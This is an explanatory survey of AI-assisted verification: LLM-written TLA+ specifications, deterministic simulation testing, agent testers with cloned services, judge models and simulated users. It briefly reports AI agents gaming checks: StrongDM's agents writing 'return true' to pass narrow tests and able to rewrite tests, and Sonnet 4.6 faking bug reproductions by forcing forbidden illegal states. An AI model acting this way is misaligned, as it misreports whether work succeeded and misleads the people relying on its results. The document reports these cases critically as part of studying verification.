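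All four language models in the published comparison did well at modeling a simple lock in TLA+. When they worked directly from the Raft code in etcd, a database that stores settings for clusters of machines, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the conformance check. Across the benchmark, the TLA+ models they wrote violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties.

Newer language models write nearly perfect syntax, but the team's later article for SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers, reports much lower scores for conformance and invariants. The language models tended to reproduce textbook versions of a protocol. In ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, a new vote from a server replaces its old one. The TLA+ model that Claude Sonnet wrote kept both votes, as textbook versions often do, so it could reach vote counts that the real system never would.

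The largest improvement came from giving an agent feedback. Specula alternates between trace validation and model checking, repairs what fails, and then tries to reproduce each remaining bug in the real code. Its developers compared it with plain Claude Code on five other systems:

| What wrote the TLA+ | Syntax | Runs in TLC | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, etcd's Raft | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
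| Newer language models, average over eleven systems | Near 100% | 30% to 92% (range) | 46% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, five other systems | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| Specula with Opus 4.8, the same five systems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Specula found 62 bugs in those five systems, while plain Claude Code found two. Giving Claude Code the standard TLA+ tools raised its total only to three. Specula's results also depended on the language model. It found ten of the 62 bugs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5.

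Specula found 249 bugs across 48 systems, at a median cost of $57 per system. The team reported 89 of them, and the systems' developers have confirmed 68. One was a deadlock that had gone unnoticed for about five years in a library of the GCC compiler. The agent reproduced it by adding a pause in the code, which made the rare order of events that causes the deadlock happen every time.

The team was evaluating its own system, but a failure that anyone can reproduce in the real code is strong evidence. Reproductions also need checking, because in six cases Sonnet 4.6 "reproduced" a false bug by putting the running program into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade. The invariants are harder to judge than the bugs because 87% were based at least partly on the code and its comments, so they could repeat the code's mistakes.

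Agents do worse without code to read, at least when they use smaller language models. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 downloadable language models on writing TLA+ from descriptions or completing partly written files. At best, 26.6% of the results had valid syntax and 8.6% passed TLC. Tool failures caused some of the zero scores. The study tried the stronger commercial models with only one kind of prompt, so it is weak evidence about today's best models.

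### One bug in etcd

*An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (Erdem, 2026) describes a tool that received code and four recorded runs, but no properties to check. The code used an etcd lease, a temporary claim that expires unless the client keeps renewing it. In the recorded runs, the program cancelled the lease at revision 3 of the database, then received an older message from revision 2 that showed the lease as still valid.

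Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a TLA+ model and an invariant that ruled this out. TLC found a six-step counterexample to the invariant after exploring 55 states, and the whole run cost about 30 cents. The bug was real, and etcd's developers had not yet fixed it.

The bug was also already public. Erdem had written the test program to reproduce a bug report from April 2026, so the recorded runs contained the fault. In a separate trial, Claude pointed out the same problem from runs with neutral event names, without TLA+ or a checker. The checker contributed a counterexample that other people can rerun. Erdem presents this as one case and wants to see the result repeated on other bugs and projects.

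### Deterministic simulation step by step

Deterministic simulation runs the real code, so it doesn't need a separate model of the system. Ordinary runs differ from one another because of things outside the program, such as the clock, the network and the order in which threads run. The simulator takes control of all of them:

1. The tester picks a seed, a number that determines every random choice in the run.
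2. The simulator starts several copies of the program, often within a single process, and gives them an imitation clock, network and disk.
3. Whenever several things could happen next, the simulator chooses one at random. It also decides when to crash a machine, delay a message or damage a file.
4. Checks run throughout, for example that the service never pays out more than the account holds.
5. If a check fails, the tester runs the same code with the same seed and gets the same failure, step by step.

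Suppose the simulator chooses with equal probability which of the two payments moves next. After the first read, there is a 50% chance that the other payment also reads before the first one writes, so about half of all seeds expose the bug. The chance that ten random seeds all miss it is about one in a thousand. The simulated clock can also jump straight to the next event instead of waiting out a 30-second delay, so each run takes less time.

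### From FoundationDB to Antithesis

Deterministic simulation became known through FoundationDB, a database begun in 2009. Its developers built the simulator before the database, according to their paper *FoundationDB*. They avoided running several threads at once and created an extension of C++ that makes the code's behaviour repeatable.

The simulator crashes machines, racks and whole data centres. During simulation, the database's own code also occasionally returns an unnecessary error or delays a fast operation, which makes rare situations more common. To check that the tests reach a particular situation, such as a full buffer, a developer can add a line that counts the runs in which it occurs. If the count is zero, the tests need different inputs or faults.

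FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* estimates that the project has run the equivalent of about one trillion CPU-hours of simulation. The developers report that Apple's CloudKit service used the database for more than 500,000 disk-years without corrupting any data. Nobody built the same database without simulation for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this record is due to the simulator.

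The simulator for TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, compares the internal records of the database's copies. The test fails if two copies have different records of a request, even if no customer has yet received a wrong answer.

TigerBeetle's simulator missed some of the database's bugs. In *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, Kingsbury (2025) tested the database with Jepsen, a tool that sends requests to a real cluster while causing faults. The work, which TigerBeetle paid for, uncovered seven crashes and two safety problems. One of the safety problems was that searches with several conditions sometimes left out matching payments.

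TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains why four of the database's random testing programs, including the simulator, ran searches but never found the bug. To make the right answers easy to predict, the developers had arranged the test data so that matching records always sat next to each other in the indexes. The bug appeared only when a search had to skip over other records, and no seed could produce that situation. Once the developers switched to random records and a detailed model of the right answers, the test found the bug easily.

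A simulator can also miss bugs because of how it models faults. TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023) describes a network fault that could leave the whole cluster stuck. People found this bug, which the simulator's safety tests would have missed because they eventually repaired every network fault and the cluster then recovered.

SE Radio reports that Will Wilson, who had worked on FoundationDB, co-founded Antithesis in 2018 to sell this kind of testing. Antithesis runs a customer's whole system inside a deterministic hypervisor, software that imitates a complete computer. The hypervisor controls execution from outside the program, so developers don't have to build the program around a simulator the way FoundationDB's developers did. It can kill machines, cut network connections, pause threads and change the clock.

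The company says that its testing lets teams ["merge big changes confidently"](Antithesis), including changes written by agents.

### Simulation on agent-written code

That is a vendor's claim about its own product, and there is little measured evidence about simulation on agent-written code. The most detailed account comes from the monitoring company Datadog. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes two systems that agents wrote there: a version of the Redis database, and Helix, a service that stores and passes on streams of messages.

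For Helix, people defined the invariants, for example, that customers can read every message the service has confirmed. Agents then wrote the code and fixed the bugs the simulator found. Each run took about five seconds. The team first required 500 seeds to pass for each component, then increased the total to 10 million.

A simulated disk fault exposed a data-loss bug in Helix, which removed messages from memory before it had safely written them to disk. Keles and colleagues say a reviewer could easily have missed this. They also say the simulator and other checks replaced code review as the main way of ensuring correctness, although people still reviewed the simulator and approved changes to the architecture. Stating the invariants precisely took roughly two to three times the mental effort of writing the code.

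The account gives no count of the bugs that simulation caught or missed, and both systems ran in a staging environment, where software is tried out before release. If 10 million independent runs of one version all pass, then by the earlier formula the failure rate is below about one run in 3.3 million. This bound covers only the situations the simulator generates, and TigerBeetle's search bug shows how much a simulator can leave out.

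### What each method misses

Model checking can cover every order of events in a small model, while simulation samples some of the orders that the real code can produce. The table shows how this affects different faults:

| Fault | Model checking | Deterministic simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Both payments read the balance before either writes | Finds it if the model keeps the two steps separate | Finds it with about half of all seeds |
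| A bug that needs one particular order out of 184,756 | Finds it if the search finishes | Needs about 550,000 runs for a 95% chance, if all orders are equally likely |
| The code subtracts the wrong amount, but the model subtracts the right one | Misses it, unless a recorded run reveals the difference | Finds it if a check covers the balance |
| A disk loses data that it reported as saved | Finds it only if the model includes such a fault | Finds it only if the simulator imitates such a fault |
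| The service becomes too slow under heavy use | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |

The two methods also work together. A team at Datadog turned invariants from TLA+ into checks in the simulator, so it could test the same rules on the model and on the real code. This doesn't help if a rule is wrong, or if the model and the simulator leave out the same fault.

FoundationDB had several bugs because its developers believed the operating system guaranteed more than it did. A simulator built on the same belief provides those missing guarantees, so the faulty code passes. Finding such bugs requires tests on real machines, disks and operating systems.

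## Agents that test running software in cloned environments

A bill-splitting app can calculate every share correctly and still have a Pay button that does nothing. Testers look for such faults by clicking through the app or writing scripts to do it. A testing agent clicks through the app by following instructions in ordinary language.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a restaurant's app splits bills and takes payment through an outside service. One test might go like this:

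1. Someone writes a scenario: "Three friends split a bill of €10.00 and pay by card. Afterwards, the bill shows as paid."
2. A test program starts a fresh copy of the app with known bills and accounts. It connects the app to a cloned service, an imitation of the payment service built for testing.
3. The agent looks at a screenshot or the page's structure, takes an action such as clicking "Split" or typing 3, and looks again. It continues until it finishes or runs out of steps. Some agents send requests straight to the app's programming interface (API) instead.
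4. The test program records every action, screenshot and request to the clone.
5. A fixed assertion or a judge model decides whether the run succeeded.

A fixed assertion could require the cloned payment service to have received exactly 1,000 cents. With the faulty `split_bill` it would receive 999, so the test would fail. A judge model instead assesses from the record whether the friends got what they wanted. It can check what is hard to express in code, such as whether an error message makes sense. But it might pass the faulty run because the record shows three payments of €3.33 and a bill marked "paid".

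*WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a model write the assertions. It divides a requirement into steps, each with a condition, an action and an expected result. In one step, the action is clicking "Add to Cart" and the expected result is that the product is in the cart. The model reads the cart before and after the click, then writes code to check that the old items are still there, that the new one has the right price and quantity, and that the subtotal has risen by that price. Asking a model directly whether the page was correct was less reliable. When the researchers showed five models the same screenshot ten times each and asked whether the cart contained only one item, they got seven different answers.

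### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, an access-management company that banned human code review, made the best-known attempt to replace it with such tests. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, describes how the attempt began. McCarthy and two colleagues formed a team in July 2025 and decided to write no code by hand. Their agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing `return true` to pass a narrow test. An agent could also rewrite any test stored with the code.

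The team turned to scenarios, each of which describes a user's task from beginning to end. It often stores them outside the codebase as held-out checks. People decide what the software should do and which scenarios it must handle. Agents then write the code, run it and revise it until it works, without anyone reading the code.

Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents itself, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. The team therefore replaced a single pass or fail with a measure it calls satisfaction:

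satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

A language model often makes that judgement.

The software manages people's permissions across other services, and the team cloned six of them: the login service Okta, the task tracker Jira, the chat service Slack, and Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. McCarthy says the clones let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting usage limits, paying API fees or triggering the services' defences against abuse.

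The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025 and reports seeing working clones and a swarm of simulated testers (Willison, 2026, *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*). A screenshot of the Slack clone shows invented employees with Okta accounts introducing themselves one after another before they request access to other simulated systems.

These accounts describe a method but contain almost no measurements of how well it works. The figure of thousands of scenarios an hour measures only how much testing the system does. McCarthy gives no satisfaction score, no count of faults that reached customers, no error rate for the judge and no comparison with reviewed code. Willison's visit confirms that the system ran, but not that its verdicts were right. The team has published some of its output, including a program of about 32,000 lines that stores AI conversation histories,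 so outsiders can inspect that part.

Even a published score would be ambiguous. If each scenario ran equally often, 95% satisfaction could mean that every scenario fails one run in 20, or that one scenario in 20 fails every time. The second would be much worse if the failing scenario tested whether a dismissed employee loses access.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of model writes and judges the code, so the writing model and the judging model can miss the same fault. The article adds that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, and that nobody knows who would be liable if code that no one had read caused a security failure.

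Others object to the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens has room for improvement. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the approach far less interesting at that price. The blog jmason.ie (2026) questions both the spending and the quality of the code, especially in a security product. In Heavybit's *Validation, Digital Clones & The Case for Rapid Fire Bets*, McCarthy makes a business case for the clones as a way to quickly try many ideas that might work.

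### How clones go wrong

According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team builds each clone from the service's API contract, which sets out the requests it accepts and the replies it gives, and from unusual cases observed in practice. The team then compares the clone with the live service until it stops finding differences. Willison explains that the team gave a coding agent a service's public documentation and had it write the clone as a single program, with a simplified user interface on top. Jay Taylor, who created the clones, aimed for full compatibility with popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to communicate with each service.

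A mistake in a clone can make bad software pass or good software fail. These are some possibilities for the restaurant's payment service:

| The real service | The clone | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses payments under 50 cents | Accepts them | An app that tries to charge 33 cents passes |
| Sometimes confirms a payment twice | Always confirms it once | An app that counts the second confirmation as new money passes |
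| Lets two guests use the same card | Refuses the second payment | A correct app fails |
| Expects amounts in cents | Expects euros | A correct app fails |

An inaccurate clone can make good software fail its tests. Someone who investigates can trace the failure to the clone, but without human review, a coding agent may instead change the app to suit the clone, so that it no longer works with the real service. An inaccurate clone can also let bad software pass, which leaves no failure to investigate. This can easily happen if the agent that writes the app and the agent that writes the clone misread the same sentence in the documentation.

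Comparing a clone with the live service finds only differences that the chosen requests expose. Clones are also hardest to check where they are most useful. StrongDM uses its clones to test failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the live service, so it can't easily find out how the live service would behave. The live service can also change after the comparison. The production engineer Dave Beckett says more generally that a simulator's model of a process "becomes a problem in its own right".

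AI-built imitations can also have many faults of their own. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted defects in 20 web apps, ten of which were AI-built imitations of products such as Gmail and GitHub. The best testing agent also reported problems that they had not planted. The researchers checked ten of these reports from the imitations, and eight described real defects. StrongDM's clones may be more accurate, since the team compares them with the originals.

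### How many faults testing agents find

A passing run is weak evidence if the agent would not have noticed a fault. Several recent benchmarks measure how well agents detect known faults. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use AI-built web apps, while *GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Android apps.

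| Study | Software tested | What the agent received | Most faults found by one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 4 web apps with 100 planted bugs | Requirements with steps and expected results | 96% |
| Kong and colleagues | 100 AI-built web apps | The request from which AI built the app | 33% |
| Hong and colleagues | 102 AI-built web apps | A document describing the app's features | 43% |
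| Chen and colleagues | 61 Android apps with 508 defects | Tasks that lead towards the defects | 57% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 web apps with 95 planted defects | Only the running app | 73% |

The studies used different apps, faults and models, so comparing their percentages doesn't show which system is better. For example, Kong and colleagues tested models from 2025 and early 2026, while the 73% result came from Claude Code with the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

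An agent can operate software well and still depend on someone to specify what counts as correct. The highest figure comes from the study in which the agent was told what should happen. Kong and colleagues found that giving GPT-5.1 a checklist written by people raised the share of faults it detected from 33% to 63%. When Teoh and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the sentences in their requirements, the share of tests that GPT-4.1 completed fell from 100% to 70%.

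Without that information, agents often see a fault and accept it as correct behavior. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Claude Code reached the location of 95% of the defects but reported only 73% of them. One app converted 421 into the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420, and an agent noted that it "works normally". Another agent created an item, saw that the dialog box stayed open, and assumed this was meant for creating several items. Chen and colleagues found that agents sometimes mistook a fault in the app for their own error.

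The software around the model also affects how many defects it finds. Opus 5.5 found 42% of the defects when run in a simple control program, instead of 73%. Detected defects were usually easy to fix, and Claude Code repaired 67 of the 69 it had found.

False alarms are common. Kong and colleagues report that agents often mistook a slow-loading page for a broken one, and that for most models at most about a third of the alarms were right. Wang and colleagues found that 31% of Claude Code's 237 reports matched a planted defect. They also checked 20 of the other reports and found that 11 described real defects, so the 31% understates its accuracy. If those 20 were typical, about two-thirds of all its reports were right, but 20 is a small sample.

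Using the app helps an agent avoid false alarms. Hong and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 review the same apps by only reading their code. It found 36% of the known bugs, not far below the 43% it found by running the apps. But only 11% of its reports matched a known bug, compared with 38% when it ran the apps.

### Compared with scripts and human testers

A conventional test script takes the same actions and makes the same checks every time. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (Salva and Taguelmimt, 2025) shows one test written both in prose and as a script. The prose version includes the step "Click on ALL NEWS", while the script locates that link by its exact position in the page's structure. If a designer moves the link, the script breaks, but a person or an agent could still find it. Teoh and colleagues checked whether tests could find the same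 buttons and fields after a redesign. Their agent succeeded in 39 of 40 cases, compared with 29 to 33 for three kinds of script.

Agents are less repeatable than scripted tests. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98% chance of going right, only about 67% of runs will finish without a mistake. A run can therefore fail because of the agent's mistake when the software is correct. To reduce this problem, Salva and Taguelmimt check before each action that the page is ready for it, and afterwards that the agent carried it out. If either check fails, the verdict is "inconclusive".

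Variation between runs can also be useful. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.3-Flash four times. Each run found between 19% and 32% of the defects, and the four runs together found 45%. Telling agents to behave differently from one another may help more. In *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* (2026), agents with assigned personas each triggered 29 to 38 crash bugs, while an agent without a persona triggered 22. Together, the nine personas found many more distinct bugs than nine runs of the agent without one.

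*Build or Adopt?* (Khoee, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared testing agents on the infotainment systems in Volvo Group's vehicles. Claude Code and OpenCode succeeded about as often as Volvo's custom-built agent but varied more between runs. They also cost 2.6 to 10.7 times as much per task to run. Even so, the researchers estimated that the two agents would make a nightly test suite 3% to 66% cheaper overall, because Volvo would spend less on engineering. Testers wanted to inspect what the agents did and make sure they followed the prescribed steps. An agent that reaches the right screen by another route may never press the button the test was meant to check.

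Costs add up when tests run on every change. *SpecOps* (2026), a system that tests AI agents through their user interfaces, found 164 bugs at $0.73 per test. The average developer at the business-software company opened 44 pull requests in a month. At that price, running 100 tests on each would cost about $3,200 per developer. Teoh and colleagues reduce the cost by saving the agent's actions and calling the model again only when the page has changed meaningfully.

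Agents can find bugs that human testers miss. Hong and colleagues report that their agents found a substantial number of bugs in apps that people had already tested by hand. They used several models, and people had to confirm the bugs the models reported, so this wasn't an equal comparison between agents and human testers. At the telecoms company China Mobile, Teoh and colleagues' system ran 56 tests on an unfinished warehouse program in 33 minutes and found eight bugs. Most were data errors, such as a menu of warehouses that didn't match the warehouses in the system.

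### When the judge is wrong

A judge model adds its own mistakes to the agent's. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs are bad, and that the judge passes 30% of the bad runs and fails 2% of the good ones:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Bad runs | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 912 | 88 | 1,000 |

The judge reports 912 passes, close to the true 900, but only because its mistakes partly cancel out. It mislabels 48 runs, passing 30 of the 100 bad ones and failing 18 good ones. The reported number of passes also changes less than the true number does. If 300 runs were bad, the judge would report 776 passes instead of 700, and if only 10 were bad, it would report about 973 instead of 990.

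To find these errors, people label a random sample of runs by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare their labels with the verdicts. The sample has to include runs that the judge passed, because a team that reads only the 88 runs the judge failed will find the 18 false alarms but none of the 30 hidden failures.

About 3.3% of the passes are actually failures, so a sample of 200 passes should contain six or seven of these failures. If people find seven, the team can estimate that about 32 of the 912 passes are failures, with a 95% range of roughly 15 to 65. A sample of 20 is much less useful because it has about an even chance of containing no failures.

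Once the team knows the judge's error rates, it can also correct the overall score. If *b* is the true share of bad runs, the judge fails 70% of those and 2% of the rest:

0.088 = 0.7*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*)

Solving this gives *b* = 0.1, or 100 bad runs. The correction doesn't identify the 30 hidden failures. It also stops working if the judge's error rates change, so the team needs new labels when it changes the judge or when the software starts failing in new ways.

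Judge models have performed very differently in published checks. Wang and colleagues used one to match agents' reports to known defects, and it agreed with people in 58 of 60 cases. Chen and colleagues gave judges a harder task, deciding from the record of a whole run whether the agent had really detected a fault. Three general-purpose models recognised 54% to 67% of the correct detections. A purpose-built judge, which first picked out the relevant part of the run and worked from a list of rules for each app, recognised 97%.

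At Volvo, Khoee and colleagues labelled one set of hotel-booking runs by hand. The judge's verdicts matched their labels on every run with a clear outcome, which was 88% of the total. The remaining runs came from three tasks on which people could reasonably disagree, for example about whether an agent that stopped at the final payment screen had succeeded. Someone would have to decide what counts as success before more labels could settle those cases.

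## Simulated users as stand-ins for people

The correct `split_bill` gives any extra cents to the people at the top of the list. Suppose three friends have lunch together 250 times a year and the app always lists them in the same order. If every remainder is equally likely, the first friend pays an extra cent on two bills out of three, and the last friend never does. Over the year, the first friend pays about €1.67 more than the last. The first friend may object to this even though every property holds for every bill.

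An app's code can be correct even if people can't use the app or don't want what it does. Companies usually check for these problems by watching people use the product, which is slow and expensive. A simulated user is a language model playing a particular kind of person, and a team can run hundreds of them overnight. Several recent studies have compared the behaviour of simulated users with that of real people.

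### How a simulated user is built

*UXAgent* (2025) describes a system that sends simulated shoppers to a website. Each one has six parts:

- A profile describes the person's background and habits. A researcher writes one example and chooses the mix of incomes, genders and so on, and a model writes the other profiles.
- A goal tells the simulated user what to do, such as "buy a jacket".
- Its knowledge of the site is limited to what it has seen so far. It reads each page as simplified text, without pictures or layout.
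- A memory stores what it has seen, done and thought. The system retrieves entries by a weighted score for importance, relevance and recency, so that the simulated user tends to ignore advertisements, as people do.
- An interface lets it click, type, go back or close the browser.
- A stopping rule ends the visit when it has bought something or can't find a suitable product.

In a trial with 60 simulated shoppers, 45 bought something. Five user-experience researchers rated recordings of the shoppers an average of 3 out of 5 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness. Nobody compared the recordings with real shoppers. The researchers noticed that non-binary shoppers bought less often, and one of them traced a case to a search for a "unisex jacket" that led to a women's jacket and no purchase. The recording alone can't show whether the shop had too few unisex jackets or the model was acting out a stereotype.

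Simulated users have three main uses. In a usability trial, they try to complete tasks in an interface, and the team looks for where they get stuck. In tests of conversational software, such as a customer-service agent, they play the other side of the conversation. In a simulated A/B test, two groups of simulated users use different versions of a product, and the team compares what they do.

### What agreement on surveys shows

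The best-known evidence that models can imitate particular people comes from surveys. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The participants took the survey themselves, then took it again two weeks later to show how consistent their own answers were. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the original simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own.

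That figure is less impressive when compared with guessing the most common answer for everyone. In the study's revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, people repeated 79.5% of their own answers. The interview-based simulations got 69.4% right, which is 87% of the rate at which people repeated themselves. Guessing the most common answer got 59.3% right, or 75% on the same scale. Simulations based only on demographic details got 60.4% right, and those based on a short self-description got 59.7%. The profiles in *UXAgent* are closer to these demographic details and short self-descriptions than to a two-hour interview, and they describe invented people.

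Even a perfect match on surveys would not show how someone uses software. A survey question lists the possible answers, while an app's user has to notice a button, remember the previous screen and decide whether to carry on. Park and colleagues also had participants play economic games for real money, and the interviews didn't help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details alone and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers combined. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28.

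### Simulated and real users on the same tasks

τ-bench is a benchmark in which an AI customer-service agent handles requests about flights and shop orders, and a language model usually plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer instead, and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 of the shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. For websites, Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENT A/B*, sent 1,000 simulated shoppers to Amazon.com in parallel with an experiment on two million real customers.

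| Behaviour | Simulated users | People | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite wording | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | 15.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Short messages | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | 29.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages that ask a question | 18.8% | 9.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Actions per shopping visit | 6.05 | 15.96 | Lu and colleagues |
| Purchases per shopping visit | 0.81 | 0.62 | Lu and colleagues |

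Simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained when something went wrong. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated customer ends the conversation only when it has reached its goal, but a real customer might hang up before then.

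Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them compare how often people and simulators do something. Each doubles the lower rate and divides it by the sum of both. For polite wording, GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48%. The best simulator scored 76.0 on the overall index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Describing the differences to GPT-5-mini and asking it to behave more like a person made some behaviours more realistic but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

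The choice of simulator also affects the result. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers blamed the agent alone for 24.5% of failed conversations with people and 48.9% of those with simulated customers. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would learn less about the misunderstandings that real customers cause.

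These comparisons also have limits. The people in both τ-bench studies were playing a part, and someone who has really lost a suitcase may behave differently. Each study relied mainly on one agent.

### Clicks, memory and purchases

In a first-click test, people look at a picture of a screen and click where they would start a task. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used GPT models to repeat 12 such studies, which companies had originally run with 3,431 people. The distribution of the models' clicks differed significantly from people's in 53% of tasks. The lack of a significant difference in the other tasks doesn't prove that the clicks matched. More detailed profiles, a newer reasoning model and more random output brought no useful improvement. The researchers work for UXtweak, which sells a platform for testing with people, so they have an interest in this result.

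Models can also remember more than people do. In a cognitive walkthrough, an evaluator goes through a task step by step to see whether a new user could work out what to do. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) found that a model with a record of every earlier screen and action did not have the memory problems that people had, which makes it less useful for showing where an interface is hard to learn. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) took an experiment first run with simulated participants and repeated it with people. The results were very different, partly because people settled for "good enough" and had trouble with the interface.

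The Amazon experiment tested whether a shorter list of product filters would increase sales. The simulated shoppers made 403 purchases with the existing list and 414 with the shorter one, and the effect in the human experiment went in the same direction. Lu and colleagues report the simulated difference as statistically significant, with a χ² of 5.51. But with 500 simulated shoppers in each group, those counts give a χ² of only about 0.8, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time. Getting the direction right once is also weak evidence that simulated shoppers can stand in for people, since a random guess would be right half the time.

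Reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 5,000 simulated shoppers per design, but the test would still measure the model's reaction, which may be larger or smaller than customers'. In the five social-science experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, simulations based on demographic details overestimated effects by a median factor of 8.2. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced the factor to 4.9. The simulations mostly got the order of the effects right, so a simulated A/B test might help choose which changes to try on customers first, but five experiments are too few to rely on.

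### Groups that simulations represent poorly

An average can hide large differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues chose their 18 tasks so that the agent succeeded half the time with simulated customers. With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time overall, but 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success at each level of difficulty was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Some of each gap could be due to chance, because the researchers measured difficulty with only five simulated runs per task, but this affects both groups.

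Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. All the participants described themselves as proficient in English, so the study doesn't cover people who struggle with the language. The study also provides little evidence that simulations represent older people worse in general, since the gap for speakers of Standard American English over 55 was 14.5 points, only slightly larger than for the youngest group.

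The main problem with simulating disabled users is that a model may not use the software the way they do. *ScreenAudit* (2025) explains that a model can guess how an interface would work for someone with a disability but can't test it with a screen reader, eye tracking or switches unless it has access to them. The *ScreenAudit* system therefore operates apps through a real screen reader. This can reveal a button that the screen reader doesn't announce, but it doesn't show how tiring the app is for someone who relies on a screen reader every day.

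### Complaints about faults that aren't there

A simulated user that fails a task may blame the design for its own mistake. Touir, Ktata and Soui, in *Grounding Persona-Driven Usability Simulation in Established Standards*, try to prevent this by requiring evidence for each complaint. Their system works in several steps:

1. A supervising agent creates a few profiles, each with a goal, a level of technical skill, any disabilities and a maximum number of steps.
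2. Simulated users try the task, and the system records their actions, errors and comments.
3. The supervisor checks that each complaint refers to something that was on the screen at that step, and that the simulated user behaved consistently with its profile. If not, it repeats that part of the run or downgrades the complaint.
4. It links each remaining complaint to a principle in ISO 9241-110, an international standard for interactive systems, or in Nielsen's heuristics, a widely used list of design rules.
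5. It proposes a fix and runs the same simulated users again.

In one case, a simulated colour-blind user couldn't filter products by colour because the colour samples had no labels. The supervisor linked this to the principle that a system's status should be visible and its controls self-explanatory. After the system added text labels, the simulated user completed the task.

Touir and colleagues tested the system on 45 prototypes that human experts had also inspected. For the ISO principles, 91% of its complaints matched an expert's finding, compared with 75% for a single agent without supervision. It detected 85% of the experts' findings, slightly fewer than the single agent's 88%. Supervision also cut the rate of claims that the recording didn't support from 45% to 0.9%.

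This makes complaints easier to check, but linking a complaint to a standard doesn't show that real users would be frustrated. Touir and colleagues compared the system with experts, not with users. Rerunning the same simulated users after a fix shows only that the fix works for them. An interface can follow every principle and still annoy people, and neither set of principles determines which friend should pay the odd cent.

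### Why a thousand simulated users are not a thousand observations

Suppose that 40% of regular diners would object to always paying the extra cent, but a model underestimates how much people care about fairness, so only 20% of its simulated diners object. A thousand of them would give an answer of about 20%, with a 95% margin of error of ±2.5 points. The margin looks reassuring, but it describes only how precisely the team has measured the model. The expected squared error is

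*b*² + *s*²/*N*

where *b* is the bias that all the simulated users share, *s*² is the variance of a single answer and *N* is the number of simulated users. Here *b*² is 0.04 and *s*²/*N* is 0.00016, so adding more simulated diners would make almost no difference. For *n* randomly chosen real diners, the expected squared error is 0.24/*n*. Six real diners would therefore be about as accurate as the thousand simulated ones.

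*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of comparison to rate 16 models on 961 survey questions. Each model predicted the share of people who would choose each answer. The best model was, on average, as accurate as 23 randomly chosen people, and the worst was as accurate as six. If the models' errors had been unrelated, all 16 combined would have been as accurate as 207 people, but they were only as accurate as 25. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

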